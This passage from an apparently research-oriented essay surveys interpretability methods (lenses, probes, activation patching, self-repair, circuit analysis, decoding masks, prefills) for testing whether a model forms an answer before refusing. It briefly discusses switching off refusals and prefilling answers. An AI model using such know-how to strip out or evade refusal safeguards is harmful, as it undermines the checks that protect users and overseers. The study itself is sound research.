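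This greatly reduced the bias and made the readings better predictors of the next token. To check the lens against the model's behaviour, Belrose and colleagues removed from the model's activations the directions that most affected the lens's output. This had a disproportionately large effect on the model's own predictions.

The training target is a drawback for testing the override hypothesis, though, because the translator learns to predict the model's final output. If some early signal reliably precedes a refusal in the training text, the translator can predict the refusal as soon as the signal appears, whatever else the layer contains. An early refusal in a tuned lens therefore doesn't show that the answer never formed. A reading of "Paris" at layer 20 of a run that ends in refusal would be more informative, since it would mean the state resembles states that usually lead to "Paris".

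### Intermediate steps that look like rejected answers

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, confirm that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, estimates what an activation causes the model to produce. They change the residual stream slightly at one layer and position, in effect, and calculate how the final residual stream would change at that position and every later one. To first order, a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, gives the answer. They average it over positions and a thousand prompts, and use the result in place of all the later layers:

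Jₗ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t ], with t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U Norm(Jₗhₗ))

The logit lens is the special case where Jₗ is the identity matrix. A token ranks high in the Jacobian lens when the activation tends to make the model produce it, either now or later in the text.

The top token at a layer can be an intermediate step rather than the model's answer at that layer. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", but at middle layers the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. With "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 reaches the top of Claude Opus 4.5's ranking first, then 42 rises, and 49 takes over in the final layers. The value 21 was a step towards 49, and nothing overrode it.

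A reading's top token can be a poor guide to what the activation does, even when the reading is close to the answer. In an example from *PatchLens*, a teaching tool for such methods (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a logit lens on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at layer 20. Copying that activation into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

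Gurnee and colleagues validated their lens with a similar edit. They replaced the activation's component along the "spider" direction with an equivalent one along the "ant" direction, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this type, such swaps produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, so the network was probably using "spider" before it had worked out the number. This makes it less likely that the swaps worked because the "spider" direction already contained some "8".

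One of their demonstrations shows that a network can compute an answer while it writes something else. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The copied sentence contained neither number, and the lens almost never showed such content without the instruction. But the prompt had asked for the calculation, and a model that refuses a question may have had no comparable reason to work out the answer.

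The lens can also miss concepts that the model represents, which limits what a negative result can show. It can display only concepts that have a single token, so a model could fully represent a multi-word chemical name without the whole name ever appearing. The lens's output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next word.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

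A linear probe looks for one property instead of ranking the whole vocabulary. A researcher labels a set of prompts, records the model's activation on each at some layer, and fits

ŷ = softmax(W hₗ + b)

so that the predictions ŷ match the labels. The test is how well it does on prompts that it wasn't trained on. The answer doesn't have to lie along any token's output direction, so a probe can pick up content that a lens misses.

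The researcher supplies the labels, however, and the probe may learn the task from them. If the training prompts include "France" with the label "Paris", the probe can memorise the pair and predict "Paris" from any activation that encodes "France", even if the activation does not encode the capital.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a control for this in 2019. They train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and, as Barez and colleagues explain, subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones:

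selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

If the probe does well on random labels, it has enough capacity to memorise. A second control fits the probe to an untrained copy of the network, whose activations still depend on the prompt but contain no learned facts. If "Paris" is just as easy to decode from the untrained copy, the result does not depend on what the network learned in training.

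*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) is a good example of a readout with controls, and it uses a simpler classifier than a fitted probe. Rana collected 2,256 factual questions with only 62 different answers, so many questions shared an answer, such as the citizenship "Argentina". For each answer and layer, he averaged the activations from the training questions to which the model had given that answer, then assigned each test question to the answer whose average was nearest. The training and test questions were about different people, towns and films, so the classifier could not rely on having memorised the subject.

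In Llama-3.1-8B, this method identified the model's answer for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15, rising to 94% later. With shuffled answers, accuracy across the four models Rana tested was 6–8%. A classifier given only the question's spelling reached 11–18%, probably mostly because some names sound as if they come from a particular country. The model had clearly added information beyond the spelling. The sudden jump between layers may be due more to the method than to the model, since Rana notes that trained classifiers don't show it.

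Rana also removed the components along the output vectors of all 62 answers' tokens from every activation, and accuracy late in the network stayed at 94%. A logit lens would have had little left to detect, because it scores "Argentina" by almost exactly the component Rana removed. This is probably the clearest illustration of why a missing token doesn't prove that the content is absent.

To apply this to refusals, a researcher could build the averages from questions that a model answers and compare them with its activations on similar questions that it refuses. If the activations for a refused question were close to the average for "Paris", and those for the controls were not, that would be fairly good evidence that the answer was present. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the answer might be missing or refusing might move the activations so far that the averages no longer fit.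 A more flexible probe could cope with such a shift, but it would also be more capable of computing the answer itself.

### Using a language model as the decoder

Patchscopes, published by Ghandeharioun and colleagues in 2024, hands the decoding to a language model, often the same one that produced the activation. Researchers run the model on the prompt of interest and save one activation. They then run it on an inspection prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which establishes a pattern of repetition. At a chosen layer they replace the activation at the question mark with the saved one, and the remaining layers continue from there. If the saved activation represents "Paris", the model may complete the pattern with "Paris". In symbols,

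description = f(p[h* ← hₗ])

where f is the model, p is the inspection prompt and h* is the activation that hₗ replaces.

No training is needed when both runs use the same model, but the inserted activation comes from another context and perhaps another layer. The model never encountered such mixtures in training and may produce nonsense, so a failure is weak evidence that the activation lacks the information. A success can also mislead, because the usual practice is to insert the activation at every layer in turn and count a success if any output contains the answer. For a 32-layer model, that means 32 attempts. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 73% with this practice on questions about which sport an athlete plays, and 16% with a single source layer and a single target layer.

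Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs by fine-tuning a second language model, the verbaliser, on activations paired with questions and answers about them. In principle, one could then give the verbaliser activations from a model that is refusing to answer and ask what the answer was.

The trouble is that the verbaliser knows things as well. Li and colleagues tested this by giving a decoder the original prompt and the question but no activations. On six kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies, the average scores were:

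| Model | Prompt only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 64% | 38% |
| Ministral-8B | 68% | 61% | 27% |

On average, having the activations gave no advantage. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and on most of these tasks, answers based on its reconstructions were about as good as LIT's. A verbaliser could be implicitly reconstructing the prompt and answering from that. These results show that the benchmark can't be used to distinguish reading from guessing, but they don't establish whether verbalisers sometimes read more than the prompt.

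To separate the two, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented people with invented attributes, which no other model could know. Both LIT and Patchscopes scored 0% on all six attributes, although the model had learned them. The researchers then taught the verbaliser the same kind of facts, using an expanded set. LIT was then about as accurate whether or not the model under study had learned the facts, averaging 24% across the attributes when it had and 27% when it had not. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some correct answers were probably guesses.

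This is a serious problem for studies of refusals, because the verbaliser may recover the forbidden question from the activations and, with nothing to make it refuse, answer from facts stored in its own weights. A convincing result would need at least two controls: a decoder given only the prompt, and the same verbaliser applied to a model that has never learned the fact. If the verbaliser still outputs "Paris" for that model, it is supplying the answer itself.

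Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, have a built-in check. A verbaliser turns an activation z into a text description, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector ẑ. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward, for vectors scaled to a common length, as

r = −2(1 − cos(z, ẑ))

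which is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a perpendicular vector and −4 for the opposite direction. The verbaliser generates several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those that lead to better reconstructions.

A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information about the activation, but a description of the prompt does that too. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), both parts of the autoencoder are first trained on summaries, written by Claude, of the text before the activation. The reward also puts little weight on small components of the activation. If a hidden answer makes up a tenth of the activation's squared length, and the description perfectly captures everything except that answer, the cosine is √0.9, or about 0.95. The reward is then about −0.1, which is an excellent score even though the description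 omits the answer we wanted to find.

What a reading reveals also depends on the layer it is taken from. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models with a planted secret word, so the correct reading was known in advance. For six of the words, including "snow" and "ship", an autoencoder trained on layer 24 revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. Experimenters who checked only layer 24 would have missed secrets that the same autoencoder could find in other layers.

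### Decodable but unused, used but not decodable

Even if a readout passes all its controls and "Paris" is in the activations, the network may not be using it to answer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages in various languages and set it different tasks. With a Spanish passage, the Jacobian lens showed "Spanish" about equally often whatever the task, but the model relied on it only for some of the tasks. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the activations changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (Gabriel García Márquez became Victor Hugo). When the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap.

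They found the reverse with line lengths. When asked to continue a text with fixed-width lines, the model broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and a swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke its lines. While writing, the model evidently tracked length in some form that the lens doesn't decode.

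In Rana's experiments, the answer was already readable for 28–35% of questions at the layer just before the jump, well above the controls. He took questions that the models had answered wrongly and moved the activation from the wrong answer's average to the right one's. Before the jump, this corrected 0–1% of the answers. At 90% of the way through the network, it corrected 83–97%, against 2–4% for random moves of the same size. Rana acknowledges that some of the late success may come from writing the answer almost directly into the output. He suggests, but has not tested, that the early moves failed because the answer reaches this position only at the jump and overwrites whatever was there. If so, an early trace of "Paris" that later disappears might never have been a candidate answer.

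A probe can at least be turned into a test of use like Harding's, which removes the information and checks whether the output gets worse. In amnesic probing, which Barez and colleagues describe, researchers take the probe's direction w and remove it from the activation:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the output stays the same, the network may not use the information, or it may have a second copy of "Paris" that the probe did not detect.

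## Intervening to separate suppression from redirection

Researchers might read "Paris" from layer 20 in a run that ends in a refusal. That readout can't show whether the later layers lowered the logit for "Paris" (suppression) or raised the refusal's logit above it (redirection). To find out, researchers change part of the computation and measure how the output changes.

### What researchers run, replace and measure

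Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". A researcher runs the model on the first prompt and stores the activation of one component, such as an attention head. The researcher then runs the model on the second prompt, replacing that component's activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component is probably important for recalling where a landmark is.

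The usual measure of success is a logit difference between two candidate tokens. For example, if a sentence introduces Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 Small completes it with "Mary". Interpretability researchers often test methods on this task, called indirect object identification. On such sentences the logit of the right name is about 3.5 higher than that of the repeated name, which makes it about 33 times as likely. Makelov and colleagues score a patch that is meant to reverse the choice by

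reduction = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

A score of 0% means the patch did nothing. A score above 100% means the model prefers "John" on average. They also count how often the patch changes the predicted name, which is a stricter test.

Ablation removes what a component contributes to a run. Researchers can replace the component's output with zeros, with its average over many prompts, or with its output on another prompt (resample ablation). Zeros may put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training, so the damage can exaggerate the component's importance. Resampling avoids most of this problem but can bring in content from the other prompt. In practice, resampling is the same operation as activation patching, used to remove information instead of transferring it.

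Both methods change everything downstream of the component. A component can affect a logit directly, by adding a vector that remains in the residual stream through the final layer, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Path patching separates these routes by replacing the component's output only in the input to chosen later components, while everything else receives the original.

In an analysis of GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, summarised by Makelov and colleagues, Wang and colleagues identified four "S-inhibition heads" in layers 7 and 8. These heads keep the model from predicting the repeated name, "John", mainly by adding a signal about its position in the sentence. "Name mover heads" in layers 9 to 11 use the signal to attend to "Mary" and copy it to the last position. Much of the S-inhibition heads' effect therefore comes from changing which name the later heads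 copy, but someone who removed them and saw the logit for "John" recover might conclude that they had been lowering it directly.

Direct logit attribution measures only the direct route and needs no second run. Since the final residual stream is a sum, a component that adds the vector c contributes

DEᵥ = s (c · uᵥ)

to the logit of token v, where uᵥ is the token's stored output vector and s stands for the final rescaling, held at its value in that run. The number is exact as an account of the sum. It doesn't tell us what would happen without the component, because later components might then behave differently. An S-inhibition head could also have a direct effect near zero on both names and still determine which one wins.

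### A protocol for an overridden answer

None of these measurements is enough alone, but together they can test a suspected override. Suppose that a model normally answers questions about capitals and refuses when the prompt contains an instruction not to. A test could go as follows:

1. Write matched prompts that differ only in whatever triggers the refusal. They should have the same number of tokens, so that activations at the same position correspond. Include some questions whose answers the model can't know, such as the capital of an invented country.
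2. Apply a readout at every layer of both runs, with the controls it needs, and find where "Paris" appears. Then find the later layers at which its support begins to differ between the two runs.
3. In the refusing run, replace the output of the suspected component with its output from the answering run. Also do the reverse, because a component that causes the refusal should be able to produce one when patched into the run that answers.
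4. Measure the component's effect on the answer token, on the refusal token and on an unrelated token, both by attribution and by comparing the logits before and after the replacement.
5. Repeat the replacement with random directions of the same size and with unrelated components from the same layer.

If the prompts can't be matched this closely, the comparison is harder to interpret. A question about explosives and one about cooking differ in whether the model refuses, but also in everything else the model encodes about the two subjects.

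The three-token example shows why the fourth step needs all three tokens. There, A begins the answer, R begins the refusal and B is unrelated. Their logits before the last layer are 4, 1 and 0 in suppression and redirection. In non-computation they are −2, 1 and 0, and the last layer adds nothing. Removing the last layer's contribution has these effects:

| Case | A's logit minus B's | R's logit minus B's | Probability of A |
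|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | −2 → 4 | 1 → 1 | 0.035 → 0.936 |
| Redirection | 4 → 4 | 7 → 1 | 0.047 → 0.936 |
| Non-computation | −2 → −2 | 1 → 1 | 0.035 → 0.035 |

The probability of A identifies non-computation, because in that case removing the component doesn't change it. It doesn't distinguish suppression from redirection, since removal leaves A, R and B with logits of 4, 1 and 0 in both cases. The usual logit difference doesn't distinguish them either. A's logit minus R's rises from −3 to 3 in both, so a patching experiment that reported only this difference would give them identical scores. Measuring the logits of A and R relative to B's separates the two cases, because removal changes only A's in suppression and only R's in redirection.

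Real components will often both suppress and redirect. One that lowered A by 2 and raised R by 4 would also produce a difference of −3, and reporting both numbers makes more sense than choosing a label. The result also depends on B. If the component raised B, it would appear to lower both A and R, so an average over many unrelated tokens is a safer reference than one token.

The controls in the fifth step test whether the refusal was simply fragile. Disturbing a late layer in almost any way might make a refusal less likely, so the answer could appear even if the chosen component had no special role. If random changes of the same size bring "Paris" back just as often, the experiment gives little evidence that the component has such a role. The invented countries test whether the intervention itself supplies the answers.

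### Components that compensate for a removal

The table assumes that the rest of the network stays the same when a component is removed. Suppose that, in the suppression case, a second component responds to the removal by lowering A's logit by 4. Removing the first component raises A's logit by 6, so the net gain is only 2 and the final logits are 0, 1 and 0. A's probability rises only from 0.035 to 0.212, and R is still the most likely token at 0.576. The first component therefore appears to contribute little, although it did all of the suppressing in the normal run. Similarly, in the redirection case, if a second component raises R's logit by 4 when the first is removed, A's probability reaches only 0.268.

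Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. The experimenters measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the most likely continuation, ablated a layer by replacing its activations with those from other prompts, and measured the direct effects again. Only a few later layers responded to each ablation. The effect also appeared in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might teach it to compensate.

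*The Hydra Effect* also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the probability of whichever token is most likely. Once the removal makes A the most likely token, these layers would tend to lower its probability too. This could produce some of the compensation in the example without a second refusal mechanism. Checking what the same layers do to A on the matched prompt that the model answers would help distinguish the two explanations.

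Direct logit attribution gives a way to measure self-repair. If nothing else changes, removing a component should change a logit by exactly the direct effect it removes. Any remaining change comes from the rest of the network:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In the example, removing a direct effect of −6 on A should raise its logit by 6. It rises by 2, so self-repair is 2 − 6 = −4.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) applied this comparison to individual attention heads, including those of Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text. The experimenters averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was largest, to make sure they were studying its actual role. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was imperfect, and ablating them still changed the logits slightly but noticeably.

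Even some heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention module or MLP comes after them and only the final rescaling can compensate. Removing a large vector from the residual stream can make the stream shorter, and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. Holding the rescaling factor at its original value shows how much of the change the rescaling explains.

Path patching can remove the rest of the later components' reaction. If the researcher changes the component's contribution only where it enters the final sum, the later components still receive their original input and can't compensate. In the example, this would recover the full 6 logits. Path patching measures only what the component contributed in the normal run, which is usually the relevant number for the override hypothesis. Someone hoping to stop the refusals needs to know what the model would do without the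 component, which ordinary ablation measures.

Researchers can also remove the compensating components. Each removal takes the model further from a state it would reach on its own, so an answer that appears after a dozen removals is weaker evidence about the original run.

### A model that can answer from the prompt or from memory

Refusal is a difficult first test for this protocol, because nobody knows in advance whether the model computed an answer. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied a choice in which both possible answers are known. They gave the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pairs of prompts, each containing a false statement such as "The capital of France is London", a question about the same fact, and an instruction. The right answer is "London" if the instruction is to listen only to the context, and "Paris" if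 it is to ignore the context. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction.

After fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, the model got both answers right in 95% of pairs when the prompts included the instructions.

To find where the model makes the choice, they patched the outputs of attention modules from one run into the other, at the last token only. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. Those layers could carry either the answer itself or only the decision about where to get it. To tell which, they patched activations from the run that should answer "London" into the run that should answer "Paris", and read out the result with a version of Patchscopes. The probability of "London" stayed low until after layer 24, so layers 12 to 16 seem to carry the decision, which later layers use to fetch an answer.

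Two further sets of prompts support this. In one, the model always had to ignore the context, and the questions differed (France or Italy). In the other, it always had to use the context, and the false statements differed (London or Rome). The remembered answer entered mainly through layers 13 to 18 and partly through layer 24. The answer from the prompt entered mainly after layer 24. Transferring either answer effectively required patching layer 24.

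Minder and colleagues then looked for a single direction that carries the decision after layer 16. If u is a vector of length one, hₜ is the residual stream in the run they are changing and hₛ is the residual stream in the other run, the patched state is

h̃ₜ = hₜ − (u · hₜ)u + (u · hₛ)u

The swap changes only the component along u. Training adjusted u so that the swap would make the model give the answer the other instruction called for. The objective was cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability for that answer.

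The researchers then removed the instruction from the prompt and set the coordinate along u by hand at one layer, to 6 for answering from the context and −6 for answering from memory. Setting this one number produced both correct answers for 83% of pairs, compared with 95% with written instructions.

The direction wasn't just a product of the fine-tuning. Intervening on it in the original instruct model, which had never seen the task, produced both correct answers for 73% of pairs without examples, far more than instructions did. In the base model without examples, the score was 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to that model not being trained to follow instructions. Across versions of the model, accuracy correlated strongly (0.908) with how far apart the two instructions were along this direction. They found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. The models did better when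 the prompt stated the answer outright than when they had to use the false statement as one step in a calculation.

This is redirection in the sense that the model can still answer "Paris", and one internal setting determines whether it gives that answer or another. It is less clear whether it meets the stricter definition, in which "Paris" keeps its support at the last position while "London" rises above it. The readout gave probabilities, which can't show whether an answer's own logit fell. The search procedure also relies partly on such probabilities to label layer 24 an "inhibition layer". Minder and colleagues suggest that this layer may instead load one answer or the other depending on the decision. In that case the unchosen answer might never reach the last position, which would be closer to non-computation. Measuring both answers' logits against those of unrelated tokens would help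 settle this.

The model appears to select a source here before most of the answer arrives. If a refusal worked the same way, the model could select it before there was any answer to override.

### Patches that open a new route

Training a direction to change the output may find a way of changing it that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues showed this with a small linear network. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1, and adds the results, so the output is x. The first hidden number varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is always 0, though changing it would strongly affect the output. Only the third carries the input to the output.

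Suppose we run this network with an input of 1 and patch it from a run with an input of 5. Patching the third number alone changes the output from 1 to 5. Patching the first or second alone doesn't change the output. But if we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch produces the same output without changing the third number, which normally carries the information to the output. It uses the variation in the first number to activate the second, which Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

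They found what looks like the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction in the activations of the layer 8 MLP, which the earlier analysis had found contributes little to the indirect object task. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP activation, which includes that direction, increased it by 8%, slightly helping the original answer. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the MLP's output, the reduction from patching along it fell to 13.5%, even though the removed part had no effect by itself.

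Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test used to detect one would, on its own, also count the third hidden number in the toy network as illusory, even though everyone, including Makelov and colleagues, agrees that this direction carries the signal. Removing the part of the direction that can't affect the output lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8, a loss of 80% of the effect.

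They also think the GPT-2 result is weak, since the patch changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases and the model gets 91.6% of such sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that when several components contribute to the same signal, one that reliably moves the logits about halfway matters even if it rarely changes the prediction, because three such components together would change it.

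The reply rebuts the particular test but doesn't explain why patching one direction in the MLP had a large effect when patching the whole MLP activation did not. Wu and colleagues would regard such a finding as interesting evidence of latent causal structure, and it may be that for someone who wants to control a model. But if the patch opened a route that the network wasn't using, it can produce an answer that nothing had overridden.

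Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, turn the comparison with the whole activation into a general check. Patching the whole activation at a position transfers everything the network computed there, and it involves no training that could find an unusual route. They prove that if you split the activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the effects sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts' combined effect is in the opposite direction.

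For example, suppose that the states of two runs differ at some point by Δ = (1, 0), and that the output depends on the state through w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state changes the output by w · Δ = 1. Patching along a direction d of length one changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ). This change is largest, at 1.207, when d points halfway between w and Δ, and the perpendicular direction contributes the remaining −0.207. The direction with the largest effect therefore moves the state partly along the second coordinate, even though the runs don't differ in that coordinate. A larger effect is not evidence that a direction has isolated the right information.

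Tanyel and Ayvaz used cross-entropy to train directions throughout six small models, with each direction at a single site, meaning one layer and one region of the sentence. Intervening on the direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the difference between the prompts could reach. At 4,300 sites, the direction changed the output even though patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, alone or together with another region. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of swapping the entire input.

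Much of the learned directions' excess effect over whole-state patching came from attention. Holding the attention weights fixed after the patched site, as in path patching, removed 58% of the summed excess. A learned direction can make the last position attend more to the patched word, even when patching the whole state leaves this attention nearly unchanged. The excess also depended on the training objective. Directions trained to match the effect of patching the whole state, instead of to maximise the desired answer, had effects close to it.

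Their check would miss the problem in the toy network, where patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state. Comparing effect sizes can reveal an effect that is too large for the site, but an effect of normal size may still come through the wrong route.

Minder and colleagues trained their direction with cross-entropy, the objective that tends to inflate effects, so the 83% from the experiments with Llama is good evidence that the direction can control the answer but weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on it. It helps that patching complete attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 switched the answer without any learned direction, and that the direction also worked in models it wasn't trained on. In a study of refusals, a researcher who trained a direction to bring back answers should likewise patch in the whole state at the same site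 from the matched run in which the model answers. If that had no effect, we would learn little about the refusal from the trained direction's success.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Two researchers who follow the protocol may still reach different explanations. Interpretability researchers often describe a behaviour by its circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that can reproduce it, and more than one subset may do so. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls a model's circuits non-unique when two different ones match the model's performance on a task to within a chosen tolerance. It measures how much the circuits differ by the share of connections they have in common.

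The choice of circuit could affect whether a refusal is judged to involve suppression. Suppose one component lowers the answer's logit by 6, a second raises it by 6, and a third raises the refusal's by 6. A circuit that leaves out the first two components reproduces the output exactly and makes the refusal look like pure redirection. Including all three shows that the first component suppresses the answer and the second cancels that suppression. Direct logit attribution over every component would reveal the cancelling pair, because it covers the whole sum. It wouldn't explain what caused each component to act, and different circuits can imply different causes.

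Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the alternative explanations for the behaviour of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

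They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and looking for each one in the activations. They found 159 ways to match an algorithm to the network that passed every intervention test, and both algorithms had perfect matches. Passing these tests therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network was using. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

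Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts and controls behaviour well. This seems right for an engineer who only wants to switch off a refusal, since any circuit that works will do. But it doesn't support a claim about what happened in the network, because two circuits that give different accounts of whether the answer formed can't both be correct. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve this either, because the cancelling pair described above would be the first part removed.

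Another reply is that these networks are tiny and have little in common with a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale should show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews mixed evidence from language models. On the indirect object task, different sentence templates lead to systematically different circuits, which fall into families. But models also seem to reuse components across tasks, and in Gemma 2B the circuit for making verbs agree with their subjects is much the same in English and Spanish. Researchers can test a suspected filter in the same way, by rewording or translating the question. If the same late component still lowers the answer's logit, the claim of suppression no longer depends on the circuit found with one prompt.

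## How a filter outside the network affects later computation

A decoding mask or a text classifier can't change activations the network has already computed, but it can affect the input to every later pass. If a mask blocks "Paris" and the program samples "the" instead, every later pass has "the" in its input. If a classifier stops an answer and the operator gives the partial text to another model, that model continues from text the first model generated.

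### Valid tokens and valid texts

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If a mask forbids the first, the other two rise in proportion, to 0.75 and 0.25. For a single token, this is exactly the model's own distribution given that the forbidden token isn't chosen.

Operators usually want the whole text to be valid, but masking one token at a time doesn't reproduce the model's own distribution over valid texts. Suppose an application accepts only a bare city name or "The capital is" followed by a city. The model begins with "The" 90% of the time and "Paris" 10%. After "The", it usually writes something the application rejects, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and only 10% of its continuations are valid. After "Paris", it usually stops, and 90% of its continuations are valid.

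| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid ending | Product | Share of the model's valid texts | Share under a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| "Paris" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If the operator let the model write freely and kept only the valid answers, half of them would begin with "The". Under the mask, 90% do. Both first tokens can lead to a valid answer, so the mask forbids neither. It acts only later, when it forces an answer that began with "The" into a form the model would rarely have chosen. Correct conditioning would pick each token v according to

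P(v | text so far, valid whole) ∝ P(v | text so far) × P(valid ending | text so far, v)

whereas a mask replaces the last factor with 1 if any valid ending exists and 0 if none does. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes this distortion in systems that make a model follow a formal grammar, and proposes an algorithm that uses earlier samples to estimate the missing factor.

A simpler way to get the right distribution is to sample complete answers and discard the invalid ones. In the example, 18% of answers are valid, so this takes between five and six attempts on average. Each attempt starts again from the prompt, so rejected attempts don't affect later ones. The mask needs only one attempt, but it makes the network continue an answer to which it had given a low probability. Someone who saw only the masked outputs would also overestimate the probability that the model gives "The" among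 valid answers.

A mask can prevent a computation. Each pass has a fixed number of layers, so models often handle long calculations by writing out intermediate steps, which later passes read. A mask that allows only a final number stops the model from writing those steps. If the number is wrong, the network may never have computed a correct answer for the mask to override.

The evidence on whether format constraints harm reasoning is mixed. *CRANE* (2025), a paper on constrained generation, argues on theoretical grounds that formats allowing only a final answer weaken reasoning, and that adding rules for intermediate steps avoids the loss. But *Generating Structured Outputs from Language Models* (2025) reports slightly higher accuracy with constrained decoding than without it, including on grade-school mathematics. The two findings are compatible, because valid JSON can include a field for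 intermediate steps. I suspect a format does most harm when it leaves no room for those steps, but these results don't settle how large the effect is in general.

### After an unlikely token

The next pass doesn't receive the old logits, but the network still responds to how likely the last token was. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a fixed context, appended one token from a chosen rank in the model's distribution, and measured how uncertain the model was about the token after that.

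They define the surprise S of a token as −ln of its probability. The entropy H is the average surprise when the model samples freely. If H′ is the entropy of the next distribution, they found approximately

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a (S − H) / H + β

A token that is more surprising than average therefore tends to leave the model less certain about what follows. The sensitivity a was similar for the base and instruct models. The constant β was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chats, where the model becomes more certain even after a token of average surprise.

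A mask tends to raise S. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average surprise is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If a mask forbids the first token, the average surprise of the sampled token, measured by the model's original probabilities, rises to 1.48 nats. G. and Lindsey didn't study masks, but the network processes an appended token the same way whether it results from a mask or an experimenter's choice. Their formula implies that a mask should often make the next prediction less certain.

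They also found directions in the activations that track how surprising a token is. Steering the first 40 layers towards states typical of surprising tokens raised the entropy of the output, and steering them towards states typical of unsurprising tokens lowered it. The network therefore uses an internal estimate of how well the latest token fits its predictions. To form that estimate, it must either recompute its prediction for that token or read that prediction from cached activations.

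### Words put in the model's mouth

A user or an operator can write the beginning of a model's answer, called a prefill, and let the model continue. A prefill can override the network's choice of words more completely than a mask, because the inserted text may be something the network would almost never have sampled. But the activations at earlier positions remain in the cache and may still carry information about what the model was going to write.

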